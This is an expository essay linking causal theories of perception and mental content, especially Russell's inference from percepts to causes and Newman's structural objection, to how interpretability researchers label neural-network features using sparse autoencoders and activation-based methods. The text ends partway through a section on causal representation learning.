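# Causal theories of perception and what neural-network features represent

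## Representation, causes and neural-network features

Causal theories of perception and of mental content hold that a perceptual state is about what causes it, or about what it reliably carries information about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal theories of mental content* (2010) starts with the simplest version, in which thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause those mental representations. The informational version requires only that a state carry information about a condition, which it does when its occurrence changes the probability of that condition, as smoke does for fire.

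Philosophers developed these theories with people and animals in mind. Bertrand Russell wanted to explain how anyone could know about physical objects, H. P. Grice wanted to analyse what it is to see something, and in the 1980s Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan developed general theories of what gives mental states their meaning. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal computations of artificial neural networks, have since come to a similar question through engineering. When they find a component that responds to certain inputs, they want to know what it represents. Their usual method relies on a causal theory, whether or not they intend it to.

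### Vehicle and content

A kitchen thermometer holds a column of dyed alcohol that expands as it warms. A height of 62 millimetres represents, say, that the air in the kitchen is at 21 degrees. Philosophers call the column's height the vehicle and what it represents the content. Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, describes a vehicle as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and is responsible for producing behaviour.

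The two can come apart. If the sun falls on the glass, the column may climb to the 30-degree mark while the air stays at 21. Nothing is wrong with the alcohol, which is as tall as alcohol at that warmth ought to be. What is wrong is the content. A representation, in the sense that matters for causal theories, is an inner state that is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate in this way. (Machine-learning papers often use the word more loosely, for any pattern of activity in the middle of a network.)

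Suppose a network sorts photographs by the animal they show. One unit, a single place where the network computes a number, gives a high number for photographs of horses and a number near zero for almost everything else, but it sometimes gives a high number for a cow seen at night. This unit is hypothetical, but similar ones exist. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work going back to 2014 that found individual units detecting objects in image networks. The vehicle here is the number, such as 8.3, and a natural first guess is that the content is that there is a horse. Whether the content also includes cows seen at night is an instance of what Fodor called the disjunction problem.

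The thermometer's manufacturer printed a scale beside the alcohol, so anyone can look up what a height of 62 millimetres means. The unit has no such scale, so if it has a content, something else must fix that content. A theory of content is an account of what that something is. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask what makes a representation one of cats rather than of dogs or of cat-shaped things. The candidates they list for a network are its vectors' relations to inputs, to outputs, to the training examples, or to one another.

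### Which object, what content, what knowledge

Philosophers have used "causal theory" for answers to three different questions, and an answer to one is easily mistaken for an answer to another. An example helps distinguish the questions. Maria sees a man step off a bus across the street. She thinks he is her friend Tom, but he is Tom's identical twin, Tim.

Maria surely sees Tim, since the light that reached her eyes came from him. Alston (1990), in *Externalist Theories of Perception*, reserves the name "theory of perception" for attempts to give necessary and sufficient conditions for perceiving a certain physical object. How Maria's experience looks to her cannot settle whom she sees, because Tom would have looked the same. *Objects, Seeing, and Object-Seeing* makes the same point with two visually identical cars, and credits Grice (1961), in *The Causal Theory of Perception*, with the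 successful answer that the object seen is the one that plays the right part in causing the experience. PhilPapers' *The causal theory of perception* gives a supporting case. Someone seems to see a red ball at a certain distance, and there is a red ball at exactly that distance, but a mirror hides it and the experience comes from the reflection of a duplicate. The perceiver does not see the ball behind the mirror, even though the experience fits it perfectly.

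Maria's state represents, falsely, that Tom is getting off the bus. Some philosophers would place the mistake in her judgement rather than her perception, but either way one of her states has a false content. The person who caused the state is not the person its content is about, so Grice's answer does not simply carry over. A theory of content has to explain how a state caused by one thing can represent that thing as something it is not.

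Maria may know that a man got off a bus, but she certainly does not know that Tom did. Causes also bear on what she knows, because whether a belief is justified or counts as knowledge may depend on the process that produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* separates this issue from the nature of perceptual experience, since even a satisfactory theory of how perception justifies beliefs, such as one that appeals to reliability, would leave open what perceiving is.

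For the horse unit, the more pressing question is about content. The unit responds in the same way to many different horses, so we can learn little from it about which particular horse was in front of the camera. The question about knowledge also arises in a different form, because a network receives only pixels or text, not the horse itself.

### Layers, directions and sparse autoencoders

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers in stages, called layers. A photograph goes in as a long list of pixel values, and text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the network replaces with lists of numbers. To produce one number of its output, a layer of the simplest kind multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the total, such as replacing negative totals with zero. Training adjusts the weights. The list of numbers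 a layer produces for a particular input is its activation vector, which becomes the input to the next layer.

Imagine a layer with only three numbers, whose activation vector for some photograph is $h = (2, 0, 1)$. A neuron is one position in the list, so this layer has three, with activations of 2, 0 and 1. A direction is a fixed set of proportions across all the positions, for instance $d = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$. To measure how far the activation vector extends along the direction, multiply position by position and add:

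$$d \cdot h = (0.6 \times 2) + (0 \times 0) + (0.8 \times 1) = 2.0$$

A single neuron is the direction with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, so *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines neurons as the basis directions of a layer. Researchers turned to other directions because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. This may result from superposition, in which a layer represents more properties than it has neurons.

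A layer with thousands of positions has no end of directions, and most are of no interest. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding promising ones. It is a second, smaller piece of machinery that researchers train on the activation vectors of a network whose own weights they leave alone, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) sets out. It has two halves:

$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

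The encoder, on the left, turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$. The decoder, on the right, tries to rebuild the original vector from that list. Each entry of $z$ is an SAE latent, and the matching column of $W_d$ is the direction that the latent contributes to the rebuilt vector. All the columns together form the dictionary. The standard training objective punishes two things at once:

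$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector. The second pushes entries of $z$ towards zero, so that the SAE uses only a few dictionary items for any given input, and $\lambda$ sets how strong that push is. The SAE could lower this penalty without using fewer items by making every entry of $z$ tiny and every column of $W_d$ long. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that researchers usually prevent this by holding the columns to length one. They also report dictionaries between 2 and 16 times as long as the activation vector, depending on the layer. The experimenter chooses both the dictionary's length and $\lambda$, and both choices affect which latents the SAE learns.

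A researcher using an SAE gets directions first and then looks for their meaning, whereas a probe starts with a chosen property, such as whether a photograph contains a horse. The researcher collects photographs with and without horses, records a layer's activation vector for each, and trains a small model to tell the two groups apart. This model is often logistic regression, which amounts to finding one direction and a threshold. If the probe succeeds on new photographs, the layer holds information about horses, but the network may not use it. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which networks encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require.

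To find out whether a network uses an internal activation, researchers change it and see what changes downstream. In ablation, they might set the horse unit to zero and check whether the network still answers "horse". In patching, they might copy the unit's value from a run on a horse photograph into a run on a photograph of an empty field. In clamping, they might hold the unit at a high value whatever the input. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains that clamping an SAE latent means pushing the whole activation vector along the latent's direction. A change in the answer shows that the network depends on the unit or latent, but its function is harder to determine, partly because other components can compensate for a missing one.

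### Two meanings of "feature"

Interpretability researchers use "feature" both for internal components, such as neurons, directions and SAE latents, and for the properties of the input that these respond to, such as a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment. Williams and colleagues complain about this ambiguity. In philosophical terms, the word refers to both the vehicle of a representation and its content.

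Confusion between features in the network and features of the input can occur within a single paper. The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two founding texts. Chris Olah and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on circuits, mostly described features as parts of the network ("Features are connected by weights") but also wrote of neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads". Nelson Elhage and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on superposition, mostly used "feature" for things like the colour red or a dog's snout, but sometimes for directions in activation space. Definitions still differ between papers. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes, while Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in activation space.

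The ambiguity matters because the two senses go with different research questions. Someone who asks whether a network has a horse feature may want to know whether it represents horses at all, as opposed to manes or brown shapes in fields. Or they may assume it does and want to know whether it represents them with one neuron or with a direction across hundreds of neurons. Evidence that answers one of these questions can be useless for the other.

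From here on, "feature" means the vehicle (a neuron, direction or SAE latent that researchers treat as one unit), and "property" means what a feature represents. Barez and colleagues use a slightly stricter definition, which requires a feature's activation both to predict a concept and to make a causal difference to that concept's expression. Including those requirements here would settle by definition what the theories of content are supposed to explain.

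### How a feature gets its label

Researchers have a standard way of deciding what a feature represents, and Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, set it out under the name MaxAct. Run the network over a large dataset and record how strongly the feature activates on each example. Pick out a handful of examples, mostly those with the highest activations, with some from lower down the range. Give them to a language model, the explainer, and have it write a short description. A prompt that the research group EleutherAI published in 2024 tells the explainer to look for patterns in the activating tokens and then to "write down general shared features of the text examples". ("Features" there means properties. A few lines later in the same post the word means the vehicle.)

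For the horse unit, the twenty photographs with the highest activations all show horses in daylight, so the explainer labels it "horses". If the night-time cows produce somewhat lower activations, they may never appear among the examples, and no one reading the label would suspect that the unit also responds to them.

Researchers can also test a label. In one version, Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model use the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher for the first five. This test is easy to pass. The label "animals" would probably pass for a horse feature, since some of the sentences about animals would mention horses.

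Every step of this procedure, including the test, concerns what makes the feature activate. The explainer finds what the activating inputs have in common, and the researcher then takes that to be what the feature represents. That last step requires a causal or informational theory of content. *Readout Representation* (2025) associates Fodor with the view that features represent the stimuli that produced them, and Dretske with the view that a state's content depends on the information it carries. MaxAct is compatible with either view. Neuroscientists took the same step decades earlier, when they cited cells that respond to faces to explain how the brain represents objects.

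The assumption may be right, but it is substantial, and many philosophers reject it in its bare form. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) reports a widespread belief that a correlation with a causal origin is not enough for content, and that the system must also use the correlation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues raise a similar objection from within interpretability research. They hold that the concept a feature represents depends on its effects as well as its causes. One of their examples is a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business and finance, and would be labelled accordingly if judged by those inputs alone. When they amplified it, though, the network's output moved towards war, and they concluded that the feature promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

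## Russell: perceptual knowledge as inference from effects to causes

Bertrand Russell gave his fullest account of the causal theory of perception in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). He was concerned with knowledge more than with content, and asked what a perceiver can infer about things when she has only their effects on her. He answered that we can infer the structure of the causes, meaning the pattern of relations among them, but never what they are like in themselves. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected that knowing only this structure is almost no knowledge, and Russell agreed. A researcher who labels a neural-network feature by the inputs that activate it also reasons from effects to causes, but unlike Russell's perceiver, she can look at the inputs too.

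### From the sun to the percept

Light from the sun takes about eight minutes to reach the eye. The process changes character there, then again in the optic nerve and the brain, and ends in the event we call "seeing the sun", which Russell calls a percept. The percept is all that the perceiver knows directly, so everything she knows about the sun is inferred. Wilson points out in *Russell's later theory of perception* that, because of this delay, people on earth could go on seeing the sun for up to eight minutes after it went out.

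The theory combines two claims. Russell thought the first, that perception gives no direct knowledge of external objects, was as certain as anything in science. He was much less sure of the second, that percepts have external causes about which we can infer something. He thought it depended on postulates with "little more than a pragmatic justification".

Russell argues only briefly against direct knowledge, because he thought the arguments familiar. Where one person sees a circle, another sees an ellipse, and if each saw the object itself, the object would have to be both. Cameras in the two positions also record the difference, so it does not come from the observers' minds. Two people who look at the sun therefore have two percepts, which are similar and have a common causal origin.

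For Russell, the inference from percepts to objects is what would justify people's beliefs about objects if someone asked for a justification. He says that people do not ordinarily reason this way consciously. Bayesian accounts of perception go further and treat inference as something the perceiving system itself carries out.

The theory also led Russell to place the percept inside the perceiver's head, because the causal process has reached the brain by the time the percept occurs. He claimed that a physiologist who looks at someone else's brain sees a portion of his own, a claim Grayling calls notorious in *Russell, Experience, and the Roots of Science*. It sounds less strange given that "sees" here refers to the last event in the causal chain. The percept also belongs, in a different way, to the place of the object, because it is one of the many appearances that the object presents from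 different positions.

### The case for external causes

Russell thought it was impossible to prove that percepts have external causes. A world that contained only his own percepts and memories would be "fragmentary, absurd, and lawless", but not self-contradictory. The argument for external causes therefore has to be inductive, and he starts with other people rather than tables or stars.

Suppose a short person stands in a crowd that is watching election results on a screen. She hears a burst of cheering but can see nothing. After a struggle she sees a remarkable result on the screen. Her own cheering usually follows seeing something worth cheering, so she infers that the others saw the result before she did. She could be wrong on any one occasion. A conjuror might fool her with a waxwork man and a gramophone, and people in dreams behave as if they perceived things. But the argument requires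 only that such inferences are sometimes right. If they are, the world contains things she does not perceive, namely other people's percepts.

Russell uses the percepts of several observers to define an object's place. People sitting round a room draw what they see and compare their drawings, which differ according to the laws of perspective. If an object takes up a wider angle in one observer's view than in another's, Russell defines the first observer as nearer to it. In this way he arranges all the percepts around a centre and defines that centre as the object's place. So far he has assumed only percepts and an order among them.

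The causal theory adds that the group includes not only the percepts but also events around the same centre in places where there is no observer, and that the same laws connect these events to one another and to the percepts. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, explains this addition with an analogy. Someone finds a large white screen and discovers that a chemical treatment brings out a red pattern. She treats a few small patches, and the red marks fit together as pieces of concentric circles. Even if she can never treat the rest of the screen, she can reasonably think that the circles are complete.

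One of Russell's arguments for believing in events that nobody perceives concerns a gun on a hilltop that fires every day at noon. Many people both see and hear it, and the interval between the flash and the bang increases with their distance from the gun, regardless of how many people stand in between. If hearing put people in direct touch with the bang, the interval would be the same for everyone, and presumably zero. The natural explanation is that something travels across the ground, including the stretches where nobody is there to hear it. Russell admitted that this argument was perhaps not very strong.

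Russell put more weight on recording machines. In his example, a man hides behind a curtain in a room with a camera and a dictaphone, an early machine for recording speech. Two other men come in, dine and talk. Afterwards, both records agree with what the hidden man remembers. What the dictaphone plays back depends on where it stood during the conversation, not on who listens later. This would be hard to explain if nothing happened at the dictaphone until someone played the record.

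Russell was arguing against phenomenalism, the view that only percepts exist. In the careful defence he gave it, a phenomenalist can fill the gaps between actual percepts with "ideal" ones, which are calculations of what an observer would perceive at each place. Geometers similarly add an "ideal" point where parallel lines meet. This approach preserves every prediction of physics. But ideal percepts are fictions, and Russell could not see how a fiction could be essential to a causal law. If people saw the dictaphone before and after dinner but not during it, then on this view it did not exist during dinner. The dinner conversation would have to affect a machine that was not there, across a stretch of time with nothing in between.

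Russell did not think this refuted phenomenalism, but he concluded that it was implausible and had no positive support. The hypothesis of external causes, by contrast, linked the known facts, led to successful predictions and had no consequences known to be false. He warned that some other theory might pass the same tests. The belief in external causes is therefore probable in the way a scientific hypothesis is, and anyone unmoved by simplicity or continuity can consistently reject it.

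### What percepts reveal about their causes

Russell needed two principles to get from percepts to knowledge of their causes. One is that different percepts have different stimuli. If someone hears two notes at once, two physically different stimuli have reached her ear. Writing $f(x)$ for the percept that stimulus $x$ produces, the principle is:

$$f(x) \neq f(y) \;\Rightarrow\; x \neq y$$

Russell's principle that different percepts have different stimuli is the contrapositive of "same cause, same effect". It holds as long as one stimulus can produce only one percept, which requires the perceiver and her surroundings to stay the same. If she puts on blue spectacles, an unchanged wall will look different. The principle is therefore safest for things that one person perceives through one sense at one time, such as two patches of colour side by side.

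Different stimuli can produce percepts that no one can tell apart. A man half a mile away looks the same whether or not he frowns, and two glasses of water can look alike even if one of them causes typhoid. Russell called the relation from stimulus to percept many-one, and considered this the basic reason why all physical inference is uncertain.

His other principle is that relations among percepts mirror relations among their causes. To make "mirror" exact, he used a definition from *Principia Mathematica*, his work with Alfred North Whitehead on the foundations of mathematics. Take a set of items with a relation $R$ among them, and a second set with a relation $S$. The two systems have the same structure if a one-to-one pairing $\phi$ exists such that, for any two items $a$ and $b$ in the first set:

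$$R(a,b) \iff S(\phi(a),\phi(b))$$

Newman illustrates sameness of structure with a random collection of people. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between any two dots whose people know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the collection, even though the dots and lines don't resemble people or acquaintance. Russell's own examples include an accurate map and the region it covers, and a gramophone record and the music it produces. When the pairing is many-one instead of one-to-one, he calls the two systems "semi-similar".

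Suppose someone hears a low note, a middle note and a high note. Her percepts form a series ordered by pitch. The principle about differences implies that there are three different stimuli. Russell concludes from the principle about relations that the stimuli also form a series, in respect of "some character which corresponds causally with pitch". Physics identifies this character as the frequency of a vibration, but the inference establishes only that it puts the three stimuli in the right order.

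The reasoning depends only on how percepts differ and how they are ordered, not on their intrinsic qualities. Russell thought that if one person saw red wherever another saw green, and vice versa, the exchange would be undiscoverable and harmless. Both would draw the same conclusions about traffic lights. But someone who saw a single colour where others saw two would miss a difference that others could find. We can therefore reason from the difference between blue and red, but not from the blueness of blue. Russell thought physics is mathematical because we can infer only the mathematical properties of the physical world from perception.

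Russell left open the possibility that the physical world resembles our percepts. He held that percepts are themselves physical events, and the only ones whose qualities we know. As far as we can know from physics, a light wave might be made of events that resemble small parts of a visual percept.

### The dictaphone and the photographic plate

Russell returned to the dictaphone to show the two principles at work. A man listens to a conversation while the machine records it elsewhere in the room, and later he plays the record. Russell distinguishes five items:

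- (a) the sounds the man hears during the conversation
- (b) the events just outside his ear at that time
- (c) the events at the dictaphone at that time
- (d) the dictaphone record
- (e) the sounds he hears when he plays the record

The man can directly compare only (a) with (e), and he has to rely on memory to do so. He finds the same structure in both, with the same words in the same order. Since (b) caused (a), and different sounds need different stimuli, (b) must have at least as much structure as (a). It may have more, but Russell ignores the surplus and treats the two as similar. The same reasoning connects (d) with (e). So (b) and (d) are similar, although one is a disturbance in the air and the other a recording. This similarity occurs whenever the machine is working, so it cannot be chance. Russell infers that (c), the events at the dictaphone, had the same structure too.

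The dictaphone could have stood anywhere near the speakers, so events with the structure of the conversation must have been going on throughout that region, whether or not an ear was there. Photographs support the same conclusion about light. This is a strong argument that something was happening all over the room, but it sets only a minimum on how much structure those events had, because Russell leaves out any detail in the air that the man did not hear.

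A percept need not resemble its cause, even in general form. A vibration causes the sensation of red, which seems steady. We can still infer the cause from the percept, provided that different vibrations produce different colours.

Russell saw no great difference between perceivers and instruments. A photographic plate, like an eye, responds to light but not to sound. A dictaphone even "remembers", in the sense that the right stimulus makes it reproduce an earlier series of sounds, though it cannot answer a question whose answer it has not recorded. Russell wrote that a body has a "perception" of a stimulus, in "a certain extended sense", if it behaves in a characteristic way when that stimulus is present, and only then. An observer can infer the stimulus from the body's behaviour, and a very sensitive photographic plate may be a better guide than the observer's own eyes.

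A unit in a neural network could meet this condition. The hypothetical horse unit would not meet it as a perceiver of horses, because it also gives a high number for some cows at night. The stimulus it "perceives" would have to be something like horses-or-cows-at-night. Because of the words "and only then", a body cannot "perceive" an absent stimulus under this definition. The definition works well enough as an account of what we can infer from an instrument, but it cannot explain how a state might misrepresent.

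Russell dealt with error separately, in terms of objectivity. A percept is more objective when the inferences we can draw from it about other events in the same group are more correct. A hallucination has no objectivity because it belongs to no group. A mirage does belong to a group, but we mistake the position of the group's centre. A percept that is only vague is not mistaken. For example, from a distance we see correctly that a man is approaching, even if we cannot yet tell that he is Jones.

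On this account, objectivity depends partly on the perceiver's history. Someone who has been short-sighted for years judges objects much better than someone whose sight has just become equally bad, because the first has learned what to infer from a blur. Past experience can also mislead, as when a person who has lost a leg wakes up and feels a sensation in it, because such sensations usually came from the leg in the past. Russell therefore places the mistake in what the perceiver infers and treats the percept itself as simply an event with causes.

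### Inferring objects and constructing them

Russell had not always thought that physical objects had to be inferred. Grayling describes him as wavering between two treatments. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) he inferred objects as the unknown causes of experience, but two years later he tried to build them out of experience.

In *The Relation of Sense-Data to Physics* (1914), Russell argued that observation cannot show that sense-data have external causes. "Sense-datum" was his term at the time for what we are directly aware of, such as a particular patch of colour. To discover that two things go together, we have to find both of them, but we never find the external cause of a sense-datum. We could assume as a principle that sense-data have causes, but to that extent physics would no longer rest on observation. Russell preferred to define physical objects in terms of sense-data as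 far as he could. His maxim was: "Wherever possible, logical constructions are to be substituted for inferred entities."

The method came from mathematics. Russell defined a number as the class of all collections with that many members, so he did not have to infer a further entity, the number five, to explain what two collections of five things seem to have in common. *Russell, Poincaré, and Whitehead's 'Relational Theory of Space'* quotes his recollection that Whitehead woke him from his "dogmatic slumbers" by constructing points, instants and particles in a similar way, as sets of events.

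On the 1914 theory, a table is the class of all its appearances. These include the sense-data of everyone in the room and the appearances at places where nobody is standing. Russell called all such appearances sensibilia, whether or not anyone is aware of them. A sensibile becomes a sense-datum when someone is aware of it, as a man becomes a husband by marrying. Russell still had to infer other people's sense-data and the sensibilia that appeared to no one, which he hoped to use only provisionally and later do without.

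Grayling gives two reasons for Russell's return to inference. First, an appearance that appears to nobody is a doubtful entity, so Russell came to think it better to infer material objects. Second, he found causation hard to explain from sense-experience alone. The dictaphone that nobody is watching illustrates this difficulty.

Russell's 1927 theory combines both methods. He infers that unperceived events exist, then constructs objects from both perceived and unperceived events. *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* quotes his statement that electrons, protons and points in space-time are complex structures of more basic events. A percept is then one member of the group of events that makes up the object, so inferring the object from the percept means inferring the rest of the group from one member. Russell could reasonably think this less risky than inferring something of a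 wholly different kind. But most of the group is beyond anyone's experience, and he said that we know only the structure of those members.

### Newman's objection

Newman found much to admire in the theory. Structure can express more than one might expect, including the claim that matter consists of atoms. He compares it to the London Underground. The best way to describe the whole system is to give a plan of each station separately, and then a map on which every station is a dot. In that sense the Underground "consists of atoms", its stations, and this is a fact about structure alone. His objection was to the word "only" in Russell's claim that we can infer only structure. It has five steps:

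1. Of the unperceived world, according to Russell, we know its structure and nothing else.
2. We therefore cannot know which relation gives the world that structure, since to know this would be to know something besides structure. We can say only that there is some relation $R$, and that with respect to $R$ the world has the structure $W$.
3. On Russell's own definition, any set of pairs of objects that satisfies some condition is a relation, and the same goes for sets of triples and so on.
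4. Whatever the structure $W$ may be, a collection with the right number of members always has a relation that gives it $W$.
5. So in saying that the world has the structure $W$ we say nothing about it except how many things it contains.

Four objects are enough to see how this works. Suppose that A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, and that no one else is acquainted. Newman calls this a cyclical structure, because the map of it is a ring of four dots. Now take four events about which nothing at all is known, and number them 1 to 4. Do they have a cyclical structure? They do, because there is a relation that holds between 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 1, and between no others:

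$$R = \{\{1,2\},\{2,3\},\{3,4\},\{4,1\}\}$$

Another relation holds between 1 and each of the other three events but not among those three, so the same events also form a star. Four objects make sixteen ordered pairs, counting each object paired with itself. Any set of those pairs is a relation, so there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ relations, and among them is one for every structure that a two-place relation can give to four objects. If we are told that four unknown events form a ring, we therefore learn only that there are four of them.

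Newman then considers a possible reply, that the relation structuring the world is what Russell calls "causal continuity". But if we know nothing about what causal continuity is, the name just labels whichever relation produces the right pattern.

Russell could also restrict the claim to real relations and exclude fictitious ones like $R$ above, which I defined merely by listing pairs.

 

Newman answers with four events called a, α, β and γ. He takes the star-shaped relation that holds between a and each of the others, and points out that the phrase "denoted by letters of different alphabets" picks out exactly those pairs. This relation is more than a list, since it holds for a reason, and yet it tells us nothing about the events. (Newman can give the events names because the structure that Russell claims to know already supplies a map, and each event can take the name of its dot.)

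The remaining defence is that the relation must be important. When choosing among interpretations of geometry, Russell could call one important because it involved our percepts. Here we would have to compare relations knowing only which events they connect, and Newman saw no basis for ranking them. Importance would have to be an unanalysable quality of the world, which he thought absurd.

He proposed an amended theory, in which we must have direct knowledge of at least one relation among unperceived events, perhaps "causal proximity", which is roughly the relation of happening next to each other. We can then infer how the events are arranged under that relation. Such a claim can be false, since events that form a ring under some other relation may not form one under proximity. But Newman saw two problems with the amendment. We know proximity only from pairs of percepts, and the idea may not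 mean anything inside an atom. And if we can know one non-structural fact about the unperceived world directly, an opponent may ask why we cannot know others.

### Russell's concession and the later replies

In a 1928 letter to Newman, Russell admitted that his claim that we know nothing about the physical world except its structure was "either false or trivial", and said he was somewhat ashamed of not having noticed. Elkind and Shipley quote the letter in *Why Russell Was Not an Epistemic Structural Realist*. In his defence, Russell said he had always assumed that percepts and unperceived events could stand in the same relation of co-punctuality (roughly, overlapping at a common place in space-time), which he regarded as perceptible. He wrote that he had taken this so much for granted that he failed to notice that his own statements appeared to deny it.

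If he was entitled to that assumption, he had an answer. Elkind and Shipley cite a comparison by Christopher Pincock that shows why. Let $S$ be the structural description, and let $E$ be the external world. The claim that Newman attacked is on the left below, and the claim in Russell's letter is on the right, with $C$ for co-punctuality:

$$\exists R\,\big(S(R) \text{ and } R \text{ relates the events in } E\big) \qquad\qquad S(C) \text{ and } C \text{ relates the events in } E$$

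Newman's construction makes the left-hand claim true by finding a suitable $R$, but it does not affect the right-hand claim because $C$ is already fixed.

Scholars disagree about whether Russell held the right-hand view in 1927. Pincock calls it an amended theory, while Elkind and Shipley argue that Russell held it all along. In 1912 he had said that we are directly acquainted with relations of space and time, and in *The Analysis of Matter* he lists simultaneity and relations within the visual field among the relations we can perceive. But he also says there that the spatial relations we perceive are not identical with those that physics assumes, and that physical direction need share only logical properties with visual direction. Elkind and Shipley reply that he may mean particular instances of a relation, which can differ while belonging to the same type. This reply seems strained for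 the passage on direction. Their reading fits Russell's letter to Newman well, but Newman had good reason to read the book as he did.

William Demopoulos, who discussed the objection with Michael Friedman in a critical notice of Russell's book, interprets Russell differently. Elkind and Shipley report that he reads Russell as trying to describe a world wholly beyond experience by treating it as a structural copy of the world we experience. Demopoulos objects that a claim of similar structure is significant only if we can identify the two relations independently of the mapping between them. If the physical relation is just whatever corresponds to the perceived one, the similarity is guaranteed. In the example of the three notes, the stimuli are bound to form a series under the relation "causes a lower note than", but discovering that they form the same series by frequency requires a way of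 measuring frequency.

In *Human Knowledge* (1948) Russell set out the postulates he thought inference from percepts required. Grayling lists five, two of which concern causes and structure most directly. The postulate of separable causal lines is that we can often form a series of events in which one or two members allow us to infer something about all the others. This is why we can follow a billiard ball through a game. The structural postulate is that when similar complex events are arranged around a centre and not far apart, they usually all belong to causal lines that start from an event of the same structure at the centre. If six million people hear much the same speech on the wireless, they can reasonably infer that one man gave it.

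These postulates rely on more than structure. They refer to centres, neighbouring regions and causal lines. In the version that Wilson quotes, each member of a causal chain is a complex structure whose parts are ordered by compresence or contiguity, and the event at the centre precedes its effects. If Russell were entitled to use these relations, Newman's objection would not apply to the theory. Russell now also allowed an inference from the sun's looking round to its being round in physical space, but no similar inference about its brightness.

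Russell offered a modest justification for the postulates, saying that we know them as animals know things, through habits of expectation that suit the world they live in. Grayling objects that this shows only that the habits have worked so far. Russell had warned against such reasoning with his example of a chicken that grew happier each day it was fed, until the butcher came. The postulates state what the 1927 argument left unsaid, but a sceptic who doubted the earlier inference has no reason to accept them. Grattan-Guinness (2012), in *Logic, Topology and Physics*, concluded that Russell never fully dealt with the issues raised in his exchange with Newman.

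Newman's objection is still discussed because later philosophers of science defended a position similar to Russell's. Epistemic structural realists hold that science gives us knowledge of the world's structure but not of the nature of the things in it. In a survey that Elkind and Shipley quote, Peter Ainsworth concluded that none of their replies to the objection had succeeded. James Ladyman and Don Ross, who think that relations are more fundamental than objects, deny that every set of pairs counts as a relation. That blocks step 3 of the argument, but they must then explain which sets do count. Elkind and Shipley present the general difficulty as a dilemma. A structural realist who does not fix a relation in advance cannot distinguish the true account of the world from its rivals. If she does fix one, she claims to know something non-structural and has to explain how she knows it.

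The same test applies to claims about neural networks. Suppose a researcher reports that twelve activation vectors, one for each month, have the cyclical structure of the calendar. If any relation among the vectors may count, the report is trivial, because any twelve vectors have that structure under some relation. It is a real finding if she specified the relation beforehand, such as closeness in activation space, because twelve items can form a ring in 19,958,400 different orders and only one matches the order of the months.

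Even then, structure would not determine what the vectors represent, because the twelve hours on a clock face also form a ring and match the vectors just as well. To say that the vectors represent months, the researcher has to appeal to something else. The obvious candidate is the fact that mentions of January, and not of one o'clock, cause the network to produce the vector she labelled "January". Grice, who revived the causal theory of perception, asked a related question: which of an experience's many causes is the object perceived?

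## Whether trained networks infer hidden causes

Russell did not think that people ordinarily reason consciously from percepts to their causes. Sixty years earlier, the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz had claimed that they do something like this unconsciously. Defenders of Helmholtz's idea today usually state it in terms of probability. Artificial networks offer a way to test it, because an experimenter can choose the hidden causes, train a network only on their effects, and then check whether the network represents the causes internally.

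### Helmholtz and the light from above

If you press gently on the outer corner of your closed eye, a glow appears on the side near your nose, and it stays there even if you know that your finger is causing it. Light that stimulates the pressed part of the retina normally comes from the nose side. Helmholtz argued in his 1867 treatise on optics that we see whatever would normally have to be there to affect our nerves in this way. He called the process unconscious inference, though he claimed only that its result is equivalent to that of an inference.

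Bayes' rule says how strongly an effect supports each of its possible causes:

$$P(\text{cause}\mid\text{effect}) = \frac{P(\text{effect}\mid\text{cause})\,P(\text{cause})}{P(\text{effect})}$$

Take a round grey patch that is brighter at the top. It could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. Suppose that bumps and dents are equally common, that light comes from above with probability 0.9, and that shape and lighting are independent. Then:

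$$P(\text{bump}\mid\text{bright top}) = \frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9 + 0.5\times 0.1} = 0.9$$

If light came from below as often as from above, the answer would be 0.5, and the perceiver could learn nothing about shape from the patch. If dents were four times as common as bumps, with the light as before, the answer would be about 0.69. The perceiver cannot get the probabilities of light direction and shape from the patch. Russell's principle that different percepts have different causes doesn't help her either, because a single image has two possible causes.

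A perceiver can also be misled even when she calculates correctly. A dent lit by a lamp on the floor produces the same patch, so she will still give a bump a probability of 0.9.

Predictive processing, a popular theory in neuroscience, holds that the brain infers the hidden causes of its sensory input by constantly predicting that input and revising its hypotheses about the causes when the predictions fail.

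### Why observations do not determine the hidden factors

The perceiver in this example already knows how shape and light produce shading, so she only has to work backwards. A learner that starts with nothing but images has to discover how they arise as well. Researchers in causal representation learning study this harder problem. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the standard set-up. Hidden factors $z$, such as shape and lighting, produce observations $x$ through an unknown process $g$:

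$$x = g(z)$$

The learner receives many examples of $x$ and has to recover the factors $z$. It may list them in a different order or measure them on a different scale, but it should not mix them together. The factors are identifiable if the evidence determines them up to these differences in order and scale.

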